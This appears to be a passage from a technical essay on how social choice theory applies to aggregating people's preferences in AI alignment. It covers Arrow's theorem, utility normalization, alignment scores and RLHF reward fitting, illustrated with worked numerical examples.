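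Peitler and Schlag prove a version of the impossibility for this setting. They split Arrow's independence into two requirements. Under the first, people's preferences about unavailable options must not affect the group's ranking. Under the second, removing an available option must not change how the group ranks the rest. No rule can meet both requirements and also give von Neumann-Morgenstern group preferences, respect unanimity and treat people alike. Weakening either requirement in the way they propose leads to a form of relative utilitarianism, which adds up range-normalized utilities.

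### Ways around the theorems

One option is to give up Arrow's independence condition, as the Borda count does. Each person gives a policy one point for every policy they rank below it. In the example, a, b and c get 6 points each. If person 2 moves a below d, a drops to 5 points and b stays at 6, so b now beats a even though nobody's preference between them has changed.

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, argues that it was a mistake to impose the condition on ethical methods of aggregation. Peitler and Schlag discuss Pearce's example of a choice between two options for five kindergarten children. Under the first, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer the first option, and a rule that uses only the children's preferences between these two options cannot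 take into account how little the extra toy matters. Peitler and Schlag add options in which each of the other children in turn dies instead, which makes it obvious that losing a toy is trivial by comparison.

This is a strong case for using more information, but doing so has drawbacks. The children's example persuades us partly because we take death to be equally bad for each child. Baccelli argues more generally that relaxing independence amounts to allowing some comparison between people, though not always of their welfare. The ranking also then depends on which further options someone lists.

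People can exploit this dependence by misreporting their rankings. Person 2 might have dishonestly moved a to the bottom to knock it out of the tie. Restoring independence would not remove every opportunity for this. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that under any non-dictatorial rule that always picks a single winner, someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a dishonest ranking. The theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, applies when at least three options can win and people may have any rankings.

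*One option is to restrict the preferences that people may have.* Suppose AI policies differ only in how readily they refuse risky requests. Suppose also that each person has a favourite level of caution and likes policies less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of people, majority voting then always produces a ranking, with the median person's favourite at the top.

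This restriction is attractive when it applies, but the analyst has to know in advance that people's preferences fit the pattern. When three options lie along a line like this, the middle one is nobody's worst. In the example, each of a, b and c is someone's worst, so no order along a line fits everyone's preferences. Such restrictions seldom help with real AI policies, which differ in many respects at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion can sometimes bring people's preferences closer to the pattern.

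Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider accepting interpersonal comparisons the most promising way around Arrow's theorem. Roberts explains that the rules this allows depend on what we can compare. If we can compare people's gains in utility but not their levels, the rules that meet Arrow's other conditions are weighted sums of utility, and treating people alike leaves only the unweighted sum. If we can compare levels but not gains, treating people alike and giving the worse-off at least as much weight as the better-off leads to ranking policies by how well the worst-off person fares.

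Even a rule that compares both levels and gains of utility between people is limited. Suppose it treats utilities of 10 and 10 for two people as equally good as 8 and 14. Halving every utility and adding 5 changes no comparison of levels or gains. This leaves 10 and 10 unchanged but turns 8 and 14 into 9 and 12, so the rule must treat 9 and 12 as equally good too. Doubling every utility and subtracting 10 shows the same for 6 and 18. Roberts concludes that such a rule can't become more sensitive to inequality as inequality grows. More seriously, choices between lotteries don't supply the comparisons between people, so a developer has to defend them on other grounds.

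One option is to report only unanimous improvements, so that one policy beats another only if everyone prefers it. This requires no comparisons of utility between people and never produces a cycle, but it leaves all other pairs unranked. In the example, a, b and c all beat d, but the three pairs among a, b and c are unranked. In a population of a million, one person with unusual tastes can prevent almost every pair from being ranked.

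Treating the unranked pairs as ties would make the ranking look complete, but the ties would not behave like equal scores. Suppose one person ranks three policies x, z, y and another ranks them y, x, z. Then x ties with y, and y ties with z, yet both people prefer x to z. Gibbard showed that any rule that allows such ties and keeps Arrow's other conditions gives power to an oligarchy. When the oligarchy's members all agree, the whole group's ranking follows theirs, and each member can veto any strict preference of the group. The oligarchy includes everyone under the unanimity rule and only one person under a dictatorship.

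One option is to publish everyone's individual scores without combining them. Each score compares one person with one AI, so it can stay the same when their utilities are rescaled independently, and the theorems don't apply because there is no group ranking. Readers can see whether an AI serves most people fairly well or some people perfectly and others badly, which an average would hide.

Somebody still has to choose an AI. In the example, an AI that always takes a gives the three people regret shares of 0, 0.8 and 0.4. For b they are 0.4, 0 and 0.8, and for c they are 0.8, 0.4 and 0. If the report leaves out people's names, the three AIs have identical distributions of scores. If it includes them, the reader has to decide whose loss matters more. Any fixed rule for deciding, such as picking the AI with the highest median score, again produces a group ranking.

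### Claims that AI cannot agree with everyone

Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward function to predict the comparisons, and then train the model to produce answers that the function scores highly. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies two impossibility theorems to this process and concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

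The first argument uses Arrow's theorem. Mishra infers that there is no unique voting rule for training an AI while treating everyone equally. In the paper's example, 30% of people rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 has the most first places, but if we eliminate output 3, which has the fewest, output 1 beats output 2 by 55% to 45%. (The paper attaches the two winners to the wrong rules.)

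The example supports Mishra's recommendation that developers disclose the rule they use. It doesn't show that equal treatment is impossible, since the Borda count and the sum of range-normalized utilities both treat everyone equally. Arrow's theorem implies that each of these rules lacks at least one of the five properties, and a developer may reasonably think that independence is the one to give up.

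Mishra's second argument uses Sen's *liberal paradox*, another theorem from 1970. Sen proved that no rule can give at least two people the final say over some choice each, respect unanimous preferences, and avoid cycles for every possible set of preferences. Mishra adapts this to three outputs about a political party: 1 calls it fascist, 2 denies this, and 3 calls its agenda complicated. Person A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and person B ranks them 2, 3, 1. If A has the final say between 1 and 2, and B between 2 and 3, then 1 beats 2 and 2 beats 3. But both people prefer 3 to 1, so there is a cycle. Sen's theorem is sound, but Mishra's own version of the example produces no contradiction, because it lets B decide every protected pair and A none, so the order 2, 3, 1 satisfies every claim.

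The effect of Sen's theorem on AI depends on whether everyone has to get the same output. A language model can answer two people differently, so if each cares only about their own conversation, both can have what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that unanimity and individual rights are compatible when people's preferences aren't "meddlesome". Mishra's proposal to build models for particular groups and tasks relies on this kind of separation. But people often care what an AI tells others, for instance about making weapons, and separate models don't remove that conflict.

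Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, reply that results about voting don't carry over directly. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and its voters often rank all of them. In RLHF there are infinitely many possible answers, each evaluator compares only a few, and the evaluators may not represent the people who will use the system. RLHF also has to produce a reward function that scores answers nobody has seen, whereas an election only has to produce a winner. They warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that direct public input is unworkable, since which properties are worth having depends on the decision being made.

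The warning is right, but most of these differences don't weaken the theorem. Arrow's theorem is about complete rankings, so a reward function that scores every answer fits it better than an election with one winner does. The theorem still applies with more than three options, and having fewer comparisons only gives the formula less information. Dai and Fleisig also assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. This restricts people's preferences, but three people's preferences can still form a majority cycle with as few as two features.

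The conditions they propose for RLHF also introduce a common unit. Their version of the majority condition averages how much more reward people get from one answer than from another. Multiplying one person's feature weights by ten doesn't change their preferences, but it can change the average and therefore what the condition requires.

More recently, researchers have studied which properties particular training methods lack. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey this research in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* without building on Arrow's theorem. One result they describe is that a reward function that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, when trained in the usual way, can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This violates weak Pareto, which is much harder to give up than independence, and no impossibility theorem makes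 the violation unavoidable. They also point out that a model trained on a reward function with good properties may not have those properties itself.

Halpern and colleagues discuss several ways to handle disagreement without using a single reward function. Developers can train a separate reward function for each part of the population, or adapt one to each user, although the latter may reinforce the views people already hold. Another approach is a *maximal lottery*, which picks answers at random with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it in an average majority comparison. In the example, it gives a, b and c a chance of one third each. It uses only how many people prefer one answer to another, so it needs no common unit of utility. But it selects a way for an AI to behave and doesn't rank the alternatives, so it can't be used to score existing AIs against each other.

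## What an average of per-person scores assumes

A developer who has scored an AI against each of a thousand users will probably want to report the average. That average ranks AIs for the whole group, so it must weigh one person's preferences against another's. This is true even if each person's score, and therefore the average, stays the same when each person's utilities are rescaled independently. A little algebra shows how the common averages weigh people's preferences.

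### Three averages and the rankings they produce

A person's regret share for an option *x* is how far *x* falls below their best option, as a share of the range from their worst option to their best. Their range-normalized utility for *x* is how far it rises above their worst option, as a share of the same range, so the two add up to 1. The mean regret share of *x* is therefore 1 minus its mean range-normalized utility, and the option with the lowest mean regret share has the highest sum of range-normalized utilities. Ranking options by that sum is called *relative utilitarianism*, so anyone who ranks AIs by the mean regret share of the AIs' choices is applying relative utilitarianism.

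The mean correlation leads to a different sum. Let *v* be the AI's variance-normalized utilities, *w*(*x*) the weight of option *x*, and *Z*(*x*) the average of people's variance-normalized utilities for *x*. Each person's correlation with the AI is the weighted average of the products of their normalized utilities, so

mean correlation = Σ *w*(*x*) *Z*(*x*) *v*(*x*) = (standard deviation of *Z*) × (correlation of *Z* with *v*).

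The AI has no effect on the standard deviation of *Z*. The mean correlation therefore ranks AIs by how well they correlate with *Z*, and the winner is an AI whose utility function is *Z* itself or a positive affine rescaling of it. In other words, the ideal AI adds up people's variance-normalized utilities. (If these cancel out exactly, every AI gets a mean correlation of zero.)

The third average is the mean share of pairs that a person and the AI rank the same way. The AI maximizes it by choosing the ranking with the most agreements, counted over all people and pairs. This is *Kemeny's rule*, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959. Following the majority on a pair gives the most agreements for that pair. So if the majorities don't form a cycle, Kemeny's rule follows the majority on every pair, however weak its preference is. Suppose two people have utilities of 10, 9, 1 and 0 for a, b, c and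 d, and a third has 0, 10, 6 and 1. Kemeny's rule puts a first because two of the three people prefer it to b. The sum of range-normalized utilities puts b first, by 2.8 to 2.0, because b is nearly as good as a for the first two people and far better for the third.

The rules can also disagree when there are only two people. Call them P and Q.

| Option | P | Q | Total, range-normalized | Total, variance-normalized |
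|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.25 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| c | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.27 |
| d | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |

(The last column divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is 5 for P and 3.94 for Q. Subtracting the averages as well would lower every total by the same amount.)

Range normalization picks a, and variance normalization picks b. Kemeny's rule allows either order of a and b, because one person prefers a and the other prefers b. It requires only that b rank above c and c above d.

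### The exchange rate between two people

Choosing a instead of b gives P 10 more units and Q 9 fewer. So b should win if one of Q's units counts for more than 10/9 (about 1.11) of P's, and a should win if it counts for less. Each rule sets how much Q's units count relative to P's by making some measure of spread equal for both people.

| Rule | What it makes equal | One Q unit, in P units | Winner |
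|---|---|---|---|
| Range normalization | Gap from worst to best | 1.00 | a |
| Range normalization without d | Gap from worst to best | 1.11 | Tie |
| Variance normalization | Standard deviation | 1.27 | b |
| Variance normalization without d | Standard deviation | 1.28 | b |

Nobody would choose d, since a is just as good for P and better for Q. But d is Q's worst option, so dropping it shrinks Q's range from 10 to 9. Each of Q's units then counts for more, and a's lead becomes a tie.

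### The same correlations, averaged differently

An average can depend on the form of the score as well as on the normalization. P's and Q's utilities have a correlation of −0.89, so the highest mean correlation an AI can have with them is 0.24, and the AI that reaches it has a correlation of 0.24 with each. A developer who sees 0.24 might think that the AI needs more training, when the score is low because P and Q disagree.

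The individual alignment score of Sourbut and colleagues, in the version that uses the mean and the Euclidean norm, is one minus half the distance between the AI's normalized utilities and the person's. It rises with the correlation, so for any one person it ranks AIs exactly as correlation does. But for two people, the AI with the highest average score is an exact copy of one of them. By the triangle inequality, the AI's distances from P and Q can't add up to less than the distance between P and Q, and a copy of P achieves that minimum. The copy scores 1 with P and 0.03 with Q, for an average of 0.51, while the compromise that maximizes mean correlation scores only 0.38 with each.

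We could also average the rates at which the AI disagrees with each person about random lotteries. Each rate is proportional to the angle between the AI's utility and that person's, and the AI's angles from P and Q have the same sum anywhere on the arc between them. A copy of P, a copy of Q and every compromise on that arc therefore get the same average, 42%. The three scores always rank AIs the same way for a single person, but when we average them over two people, a compromise does best on one, a copy of one person does best on another, and the two tie on the third.

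### What makes the weights equal

By Harsanyi's theorem, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. In 1999, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave axioms that only relative utilitarianism satisfies. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) describes these axioms as, roughly, weaker versions of Arrow's conditions. The important change is to Arrow's independence condition. Dhillon and Mertens call an option redundant if some lottery over the others is just as good for everyone, and they require only that the group's ranking of the remaining options doesn't depend on people's preferences about redundant ones.

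Brandl illustrates why someone might want the weaker condition. One person has utilities of 1, 0 and *α* for three options, and another has 0, 1 and *α*. Arrow's condition requires the same group ranking for every *α* between 0 and 1. Yet it seems reasonable to rank the third option first when *α* is close to 1 and last when *α* is close to 0, since it is then nearly worthless to both people.

Brandl extends the result to people who also disagree about probabilities. Before the proof uses the condition on redundant options, each person's weight can still depend on that person's own preferences, which allows variance normalization. Adding the condition fixes the weights once everyone's utilities are scaled to the same range. Anonymity, the requirement to treat people alike, then makes the weights equal.

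Peitler and Schlag use a stronger condition that makes the reasoning easier to follow. They call an option *comparable* to a set of others if each person has some lottery over that set that is exactly as good for them. Different people may need different lotteries. In one of their two theorems, removing comparable options from the menu must not change how the group ranks the rest. Applied to P and Q, the argument for a has three steps:

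1. Options a and c are comparable to b and d. For P, a is as good as d, and c is as good as b. For Q, a is as good as a 10% chance of b and a 90% chance of d, and c is as good as an even chance of either. Removing a and c therefore can't change how the group ranks b against d.
2. With only b and d left, P wants d and Q wants b. The two people's positions are mirror images, so a rule that treats people alike and ignores the names of options must declare a tie.
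3. Option a is as good as d for P and better for Q, so the group ranks a above d. Since d ties with b, a also beats b.

Peitler and Schlag's proof generalizes the second step by using what they call *polar* options, each of which is best for one person and worst for everyone else. The group must be indifferent among these, which is possible only if everyone's range-normalized utilities have the same weight.

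The argument also explains why a and b tie after d is dropped. No lottery over a, b and c is as bad for Q as d, so removing d may change the ranking. Without d, a is best for P and worst for Q, and b is the reverse, so they tie.

Variance normalization within a menu also gives von Neumann-Morgenstern group preferences, respects unanimity, treats people alike and ignores unavailable options. It fails only the condition on comparable options, because it ranks b above d when a and c are on the menu and ties them when they aren't. Accepting that condition means accepting that only people's best and worst options should affect their weights.

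The theorem doesn't determine which best and worst options to use. In Peitler and Schlag's other theorem, the ranking doesn't depend on the menu, and the normalization covers everything that could ever be available. They recommend normalizing over the menu for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve. For policymakers who face a series of yes-or-no decisions, they recommend the wider set because it keeps the decisions consistent. An AI developer who evaluates one model update at a time is in much the same position as these policymakers.

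### Ignoring options that nobody should choose

Kenneth Arrow complained in 1951 that adding up range-normalized utilities lets options like d affect the result, and called the method "extremely unsatisfactory". *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026; first version 2024) avoids this by normalizing only over efficient options and lotteries, meaning those where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. For P and Q, these are a, b and the lotteries between them. Q's utility then runs from 1 to 10, and a and b tie, whether or not d is on the list.

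Their score for an option is how far its average normalized utility falls below the highest average among the available options. It is 0 for a and b, 0.06 for d and 0.28 for c. They prove that six axioms determine this score, apart from one constant that multiplies every score in every situation. Scores from different option sets can therefore be compared, which a ranking of options doesn't allow.

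Gonczarowski and Segev's rule differs from relative utilitarianism in one axiom. Under their axiom, removing other options doesn't change the gaps between scores, as long as each person's best option and worst *efficient* option stay equally good. If the axiom instead uses each person's worst option of any kind, the same approach gives relative utilitarianism. Choosing between the two rules means deciding whether a disaster that nobody would ever choose should affect how much each person's other preferences count.

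Their method removes the influence of dominated options, but a new efficient option can still change the weights. Adding an option worth 11 to P and 0 to Q would increase P's range to 11 and Q's to 10, and option a would then beat option b by 1.01 to 1.

### Equal variance as equal say

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend variance normalization in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to weigh the theories fairly, but they expect their arguments to apply to people's utilities too. Their standard is "equal say", meaning that parties with the same weight should have the same influence on decisions.

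They first test this against cases. In one, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst possible outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. Under range normalization, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. So Sophie mustn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even though she is almost certain that she should. The absolutist theory has so much influence because it puts nearly everything at the top or bottom of its range, as either permitted or forbidden. P's preferences are similar, with two options at the top and two at the bottom. Variance normalization gives such preferences less weight than range normalization does, which is why it favours Q.

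They also give two formal arguments. In one, each utility function is a point in a space with one axis per option. A party that is indifferent between all the options has no influence, so a party's influence can be measured by its distance from the nearest point of indifference. For P this point is (5, 5, 5, 5), at a distance of 10, and for Q it is (4, 4, 4, 4), at a distance of 7.87. With a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equalizing the parties' distances also equalizes their variances. The conclusion holds only for Euclidean distance, since other distances lead to other normalizations.

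The other argument comes from the study of voting power. Suppose someone with a tiny weight joins a large group whose preferences we know nothing about. The newcomer can change the choice between two options only if the others are almost evenly split, and the chance of a split that close is proportional to the gap between the newcomer's utilities for the two options. If the newcomer does change the choice, they gain that same gap, so their expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap over all pairs is proportional to the variance, so everyone has the same expected gain if their utilities have equal variance.

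This argument reveals more than the first because it shows what "say" has to mean. If "say" means only the chance of changing the outcome, the gap isn't squared, and the rule should instead equalize the average absolute difference between options. One Q unit then counts for 1.18 P units, so b still wins, but in other examples the two rules would pick different options. Because the argument also measures each person's gain in normalized units, it shows that variance normalization meets its own standard of equal influence, but gives no independent evidence that P's and Q's gains are equally large.

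### Three objections to variance normalization

Copies of an option can change the winner. If b, Q's favourite option, appears three times on the list, the standard deviations become 4.71 for P and 4.28 for Q. One Q unit is then worth 1.10 P units, just below the 1.11 that b needs to win, so b now loses to a by 2.34 to 2.35. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that weighting options by their starting probabilities, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose, doesn't solve the problem. The weighting helps when someone splits an option into two more specific versions, because their probabilities add up to the original one. But a genuinely new option that everyone values the same as an old one adds its own probability, and so still changes the variance.

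Gustafsson's main objection concerns a series of choices. Someone gives equal credence to two moral theories and will soon learn something that slightly favours one of them. If it favours the first theory, they will choose between an option worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and an option worth 4 on both. If it favours the second theory, the uneven option will instead be worth 1 on the first theory and 5 on the second. With only two options, both range and variance normalization ignore how far apart each theory rates them, so the person always takes the option worth 5 on the slightly more credible theory. Yet each theory gives a higher expected value to always taking the option worth 4.

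The same arithmetic applies to an AI that serves two types of user in two equally common situations, where type 1 makes up 55% of users in the first situation and type 2 makes up 55% in the second. In each situation, the AI can do something worth 5 to the more common type and 1 to the other, or something worth 4 to both. If scores are normalized within each situation, the first action has the higher average score both times. A user of either type is in the situation where their type is more common 55% of the time, so the first action gives them an expected 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 1 = 3.2, while the second gives them 4 for certain. Every user would therefore be better off with an AI that has a lower average score, and this conclusion requires no comparison between users.

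Normalizing over all the decisions together avoids this result. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer that approach, partly because normalizing each decision separately can produce cycles. With two options, any method that normalizes separately just counts which side has more weight, as majority voting does. Gustafsson objects that normalizing over all the decisions makes what someone should do now depend on options they can no longer reach. This seems a serious problem for a person deciding how to act, but a smaller one for a developer scoring an AI's behaviour over a whole deployment, because the developer needs to know what users have at stake in other situations. The developer still has to list and weight those situations, which is difficult.

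The last objection also applies to range normalization. Some people may care intensely about everything and others hardly at all, but both rules give them the same total influence. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives an example with money. If one person values an item at $100 and another at $50, it seems reasonable to give it to the first. But a rule whose result stays the same when each person's utilities are rescaled independently has to treat this case the same as one where both value the item at $50.

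Peitler and Schlag give a larger example in which a monopolist can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. The single price lowers students' total benefit from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, so the sum in dollars goes up. As a share of the most each group could get, students' benefit falls from 0.25 to 0.06 and adults' rises from 0.25 to 0.33. If the two groups are equally large, relative utilitarianism ranks separate prices above the single price. People who think a dollar matters equally to everyone will consider this a mistake, but it may seem like a correction to those who think students offer less for things they want just as much because they have less to spend.

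Choices between lotteries don't show how intensely a person cares overall, so normalization loses nothing that those choices could have revealed. Instead, it assumes that everyone cares equally. Someone with the faintest preference therefore has as much influence as anyone else, although a person with no preferences at all has none. When an analyst fits utilities to noisy answers, a person who answered at random will seem to have small preferences, and normalization will scale these up to match everyone else's.

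### Comparison or convention

Gonczarowski and Segev stress that their score doesn't assume any comparison of people's utilities given from outside, and neither does relative utilitarianism as Dhillon and Mertens derived it. The rules use only each person's preferences over lotteries, and rescaling each person's utilities independently doesn't change what they recommend. This leaves open whether the rules compare people's utilities implicitly.

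Caradonna and Raines describe the same rules differently. Their theory measures everyone's utility in a common outside unit. They show that relative utilitarianism, Harsanyi's sum of utilities and a version of the Nash product for whole groups all add up utilities that are comparable in this sense, and differ only in the choice of unit. On this view, someone who adopts relative utilitarianism has chosen a unit, even if they never thought of it as one.

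These accounts are compatible. A rule can start without an exchange rate between P and Q and still produce one, as the rates of 1.00 and 1.27 show. The status of that rate is still disputed. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three views. The rate might reflect how P's and Q's gains really compare. It might be a fair rate to use even if their real gains differ, for example to stop one person with enormously strong preferences from deciding everything. Or there might be no fact about how their gains really compare, and the rate is a convention that lets people reach an equitable agreement. The three authors don't choose between these views, and they disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on the first.

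The example with P and Q counts against treating the rate as a fact about the two people, at least when the rate is calculated from the menu. Removing d raised the value of Q's unit from 1.00 to 1.11 of P's, but taking an unwanted option off a list can't change how much Q cares about getting b. A rate based on everything that could ever happen would be more stable, though it would still depend on which measure of spread someone chose to equalize. The other two views fit the rules better, because a fair division and a convention can both reasonably depend on what is available.

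Using an outside unit to compare parties still requires someone to choose the unit. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests giving one dollar the same value for every party, so that the rate doesn't depend on extreme options. But a party that hardly cares about money would then get enormous weight, because all its other preferences are large compared with its preference for a dollar. The commenter suggests using a broad basket of resources to reduce this problem, but someone must still choose what goes in the basket.

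### How collective alignment brings the sizes back

Most averages give everyone equal weight after normalization. The collective alignment score of Sourbut and colleagues instead weights people by the size of their original numbers. Write *nᵢ* for a person's normalized utilities, *cᵢ* for the typical value subtracted to get them and *mᵢ* for the size used as the divisor. The individual score uses only *nᵢ*, so the sizes have no effect on it. For the collective score, they first combine everyone's utilities:

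*μ* = Σ (*uᵢ* − *cᵢ*) / *M*, where *M* is the sum of all the sizes.

Since *uᵢ* − *cᵢ* is just *mᵢnᵢ*, *μ* is an average of the normalized utilities in which person *i* has weight *mᵢ*/*M*. The score is then

1 − Σ (*mᵢ*/*M*) × (distance from *nᵢ* to *μ*).

A person with larger numbers pulls *μ* towards their own preferences, and their distance from *μ* also counts for more.

For two people, the formula reduces to 1 − 2*s*(1 − *s*)*D*, where *s* is P's share of the total size and *D* is the distance between their normalized utilities. With the Euclidean norm, P's size is 10 and Q's is 7.87, so *s* is 0.56. *D* is 1.94, close to its maximum of 2, so the score is 0.04. Multiplying P's utilities by ten raises the score to 0.74, and multiplying Q's by ten instead raises it to 0.61. Neither change affects what P or Q wants, so they still disagree about almost everything.

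Sourbut and colleagues keep the sizes because they want to put an upper bound on how far the best achievable average utility can fall below the average that people would have if everyone could get their favourite outcome at once. That shortfall is an amount of utility, so it can't be calculated without a common unit. Their bound is the product of a constant, the average size, and one minus the collective score.

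The sizes also matter when each person has an AI agent that shares their preferences perfectly. Suppose P's agent has P's utilities and Q's agent has twice Q's. Both agents get an individual alignment score of 1. If they cooperate to maximize the sum of their own utilities, they choose b, by 20 to 12, even though the sum of P's and Q's utilities is higher for a, by 11 to 10. Sourbut and colleagues prove that fully capable, perfectly aligned agents always reach an efficient outcome for the people they serve. To guarantee the highest total for those people as well, they add a condition called calibration, which requires the ratio of a person's size to their agent's size to be the same for every person-agent pair.

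Calibration makes sense only if the sizes of people's utilities are meaningful, and choices between lotteries can't make them so. An analyst could set every size to 1, and the collective score would then not change if each person's utilities were rescaled independently. But with the mean and the Euclidean norm, *μ* would be proportional to the average of people's variance-normalized utilities, and the exchange rate between P and Q would again be 1.27.

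## Learning from the pooled comparisons of many people

Relative utilitarianism and its rivals start from each person's own utilities, which developers of language models seldom have. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers instead pool many people's comparisons of answers, ignoring who made them, and fit a single reward function with the Bradley-Terry model. Under this model, people choose answer x over answer y with probability *σ*(*r*(x) − *r*(y)), where *r* is the reward and *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). When developers train the language model on this reward, they limit how much its behaviour can change. When people disagree, fitting one reward function to all their choices combines their preferences.

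### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the fitted reward ranks answers by their average win rates against the other answers. If people choose without noise, an answer's average win rate is proportional to its points under the Borda count, which gives an answer one point each time someone ranks it above another.

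At the best fit, a small change to one answer's reward can't improve the predictions. For the Bradley-Terry model, this means that every answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual one:

average of *σ*(*r*(x) − *r*(y)) over opponents y = average share of choices that x wins.

If all answers face the same mix of opponents, the left side is the same increasing function of *r*(x) for every answer, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher reward.

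Take the earlier group in which two people have utilities of 10, 9, 1 and 0 for a, b, c and d, and a third has 0, 10, 6 and 1. If they choose without noise and compare every pair equally often, the fit is:

| Answer | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 67% | 2.32 |
| b | 78% | 2.77 |
| c | 44% | 1.48 |
| d | 11% | 0 |

The fitted model predicts that b beats a 61% of the time, although two of the three people prefer a. It gets this pair wrong because b does much better than a against c and d.

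The result depends on how the developer picks the pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair is equally likely, that there are unlimited data, and that each answer can have any reward. Halpern and colleagues prove a more general version in their survey, where both answers in a pair come independently from one distribution, such as a language model's own output. An answer's win rate is then its chance of beating a random draw from that distribution. In the example, a overtakes b if a and b together make up more than two thirds of the draws, even though nobody's preferences have changed. If some answers face weaker opponents than others, the Borda result no longer holds, because the fit adjusts for the strength of the opponents.

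Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fitted ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, this rule ranks answer a first.

### Strength of preference shows only through noise

Suppose three people prefer a to b by 0.1 and two prefer b to a by 1. The average gap is 0.34 in favour of b. Everyone follows a Bradley-Terry rule in which *β* measures how consistent they are, so someone who prefers a by 0.1 chooses it with probability *σ*(0.1*β*).

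| *β* | The three choose a | The two choose a | All choices of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 0.7% | 38% |
| 50 | 99% | 0% | 60% |

At *β* = 5, the fitted reward ranks b first, as the average utility does. At *β* = 50 it ranks a first, and the ranking switches at a *β* of about 16. Strength of preference affects the pooled data only when people with weak preferences sometimes choose the answer they like less. When people are very consistent, a gap of 0.1 is enough to make them choose a almost every time, and a gap of 1 makes a choice hardly more certain. The data then record how many people prefer each answer but not how strongly.

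Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from students. Most of these students have high family incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits most users but badly harms the students who need it to afford college.

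### How much average utility a training method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far training on pooled comparisons can fall short of the best achievable average utility. In its model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and compares random pairs of answers by a Bradley-Terry rule, with the same *β* for everyone. A training method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons.

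Suppose the three people in the example have utilities of 0.1 for a and 0 for b, and the other two have 0 and 1. The averages are 0.06 for a and 0.4 for b, so a method that picks a has a ratio of 6.7. If the three instead have utilities of 1 and 0.9, all the choice probabilities stay the same, but the averages become 0.6 and 0.94 and the ratio falls to 1.6. The ratio therefore depends on where each person's zero is, which choices don't reveal. A worst-case bound covers every zero that keeps utilities between 0 and 1, but it still requires a common unit.

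Gölz and colleagues compare standard training with two alternatives. *Direct preference optimization* trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward function, and in their analysis it is equivalent to standard training. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a way of answering that wins at least half of the pooled comparisons, on average, against any other permitted way of answering. With no limit on how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour, this is the maximal lottery described earlier. For large *β*, their bounds are:

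| Method | No limit on movement | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training and direct preference optimization | At least about *β*, at most of order *β*² | Can grow exponentially with *β* |
| Nash learning | About *β*/2 | About *β*/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about *β*/2 | At least about *β*/2 |

With a limit, standard training can even have unbounded distortion at a fixed *β* if the two answers in a pair are not chosen independently.

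To see why no method can do better than about *β*/2, suppose *β* is 5 and a minority has a utility of 1 for one special answer and 0 for every other answer. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special answer and 0.01 for each of the others. If the minority makes up about 2.5% of people, the pooled choices split evenly between every pair of answers. The special answer has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but the data don't distinguish it from the rest, so a method can hardly ever find it when there are many answers. The exact factor is (*β*/2)(1 + e^(−*β*))/(1 − e^(−*β*)), which measures how far the curve from utility gaps to choice probabilities departs from a straight line. The factor is larger when people choose more consistently, because their choices then reveal less about how strong their preferences are.

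The exponential result for standard training comes from a more contrived case. Nearly everyone has a utility of 1 for c, 1/*β* for a and 0 for b, while a tiny minority cares only about b. The training data consist almost entirely of comparisons with c, which the language model almost never produces. Because of the limit on movement, training can only shift the model between a and b. If *β* is 10 and c appears in the data 30,000 times as often as a or b, a minority of one person in 5,000 is enough to give b a higher reward than a, because those few people choose b over c almost every time. The model then moves to b, although the average utility of a is 500 times that of b.

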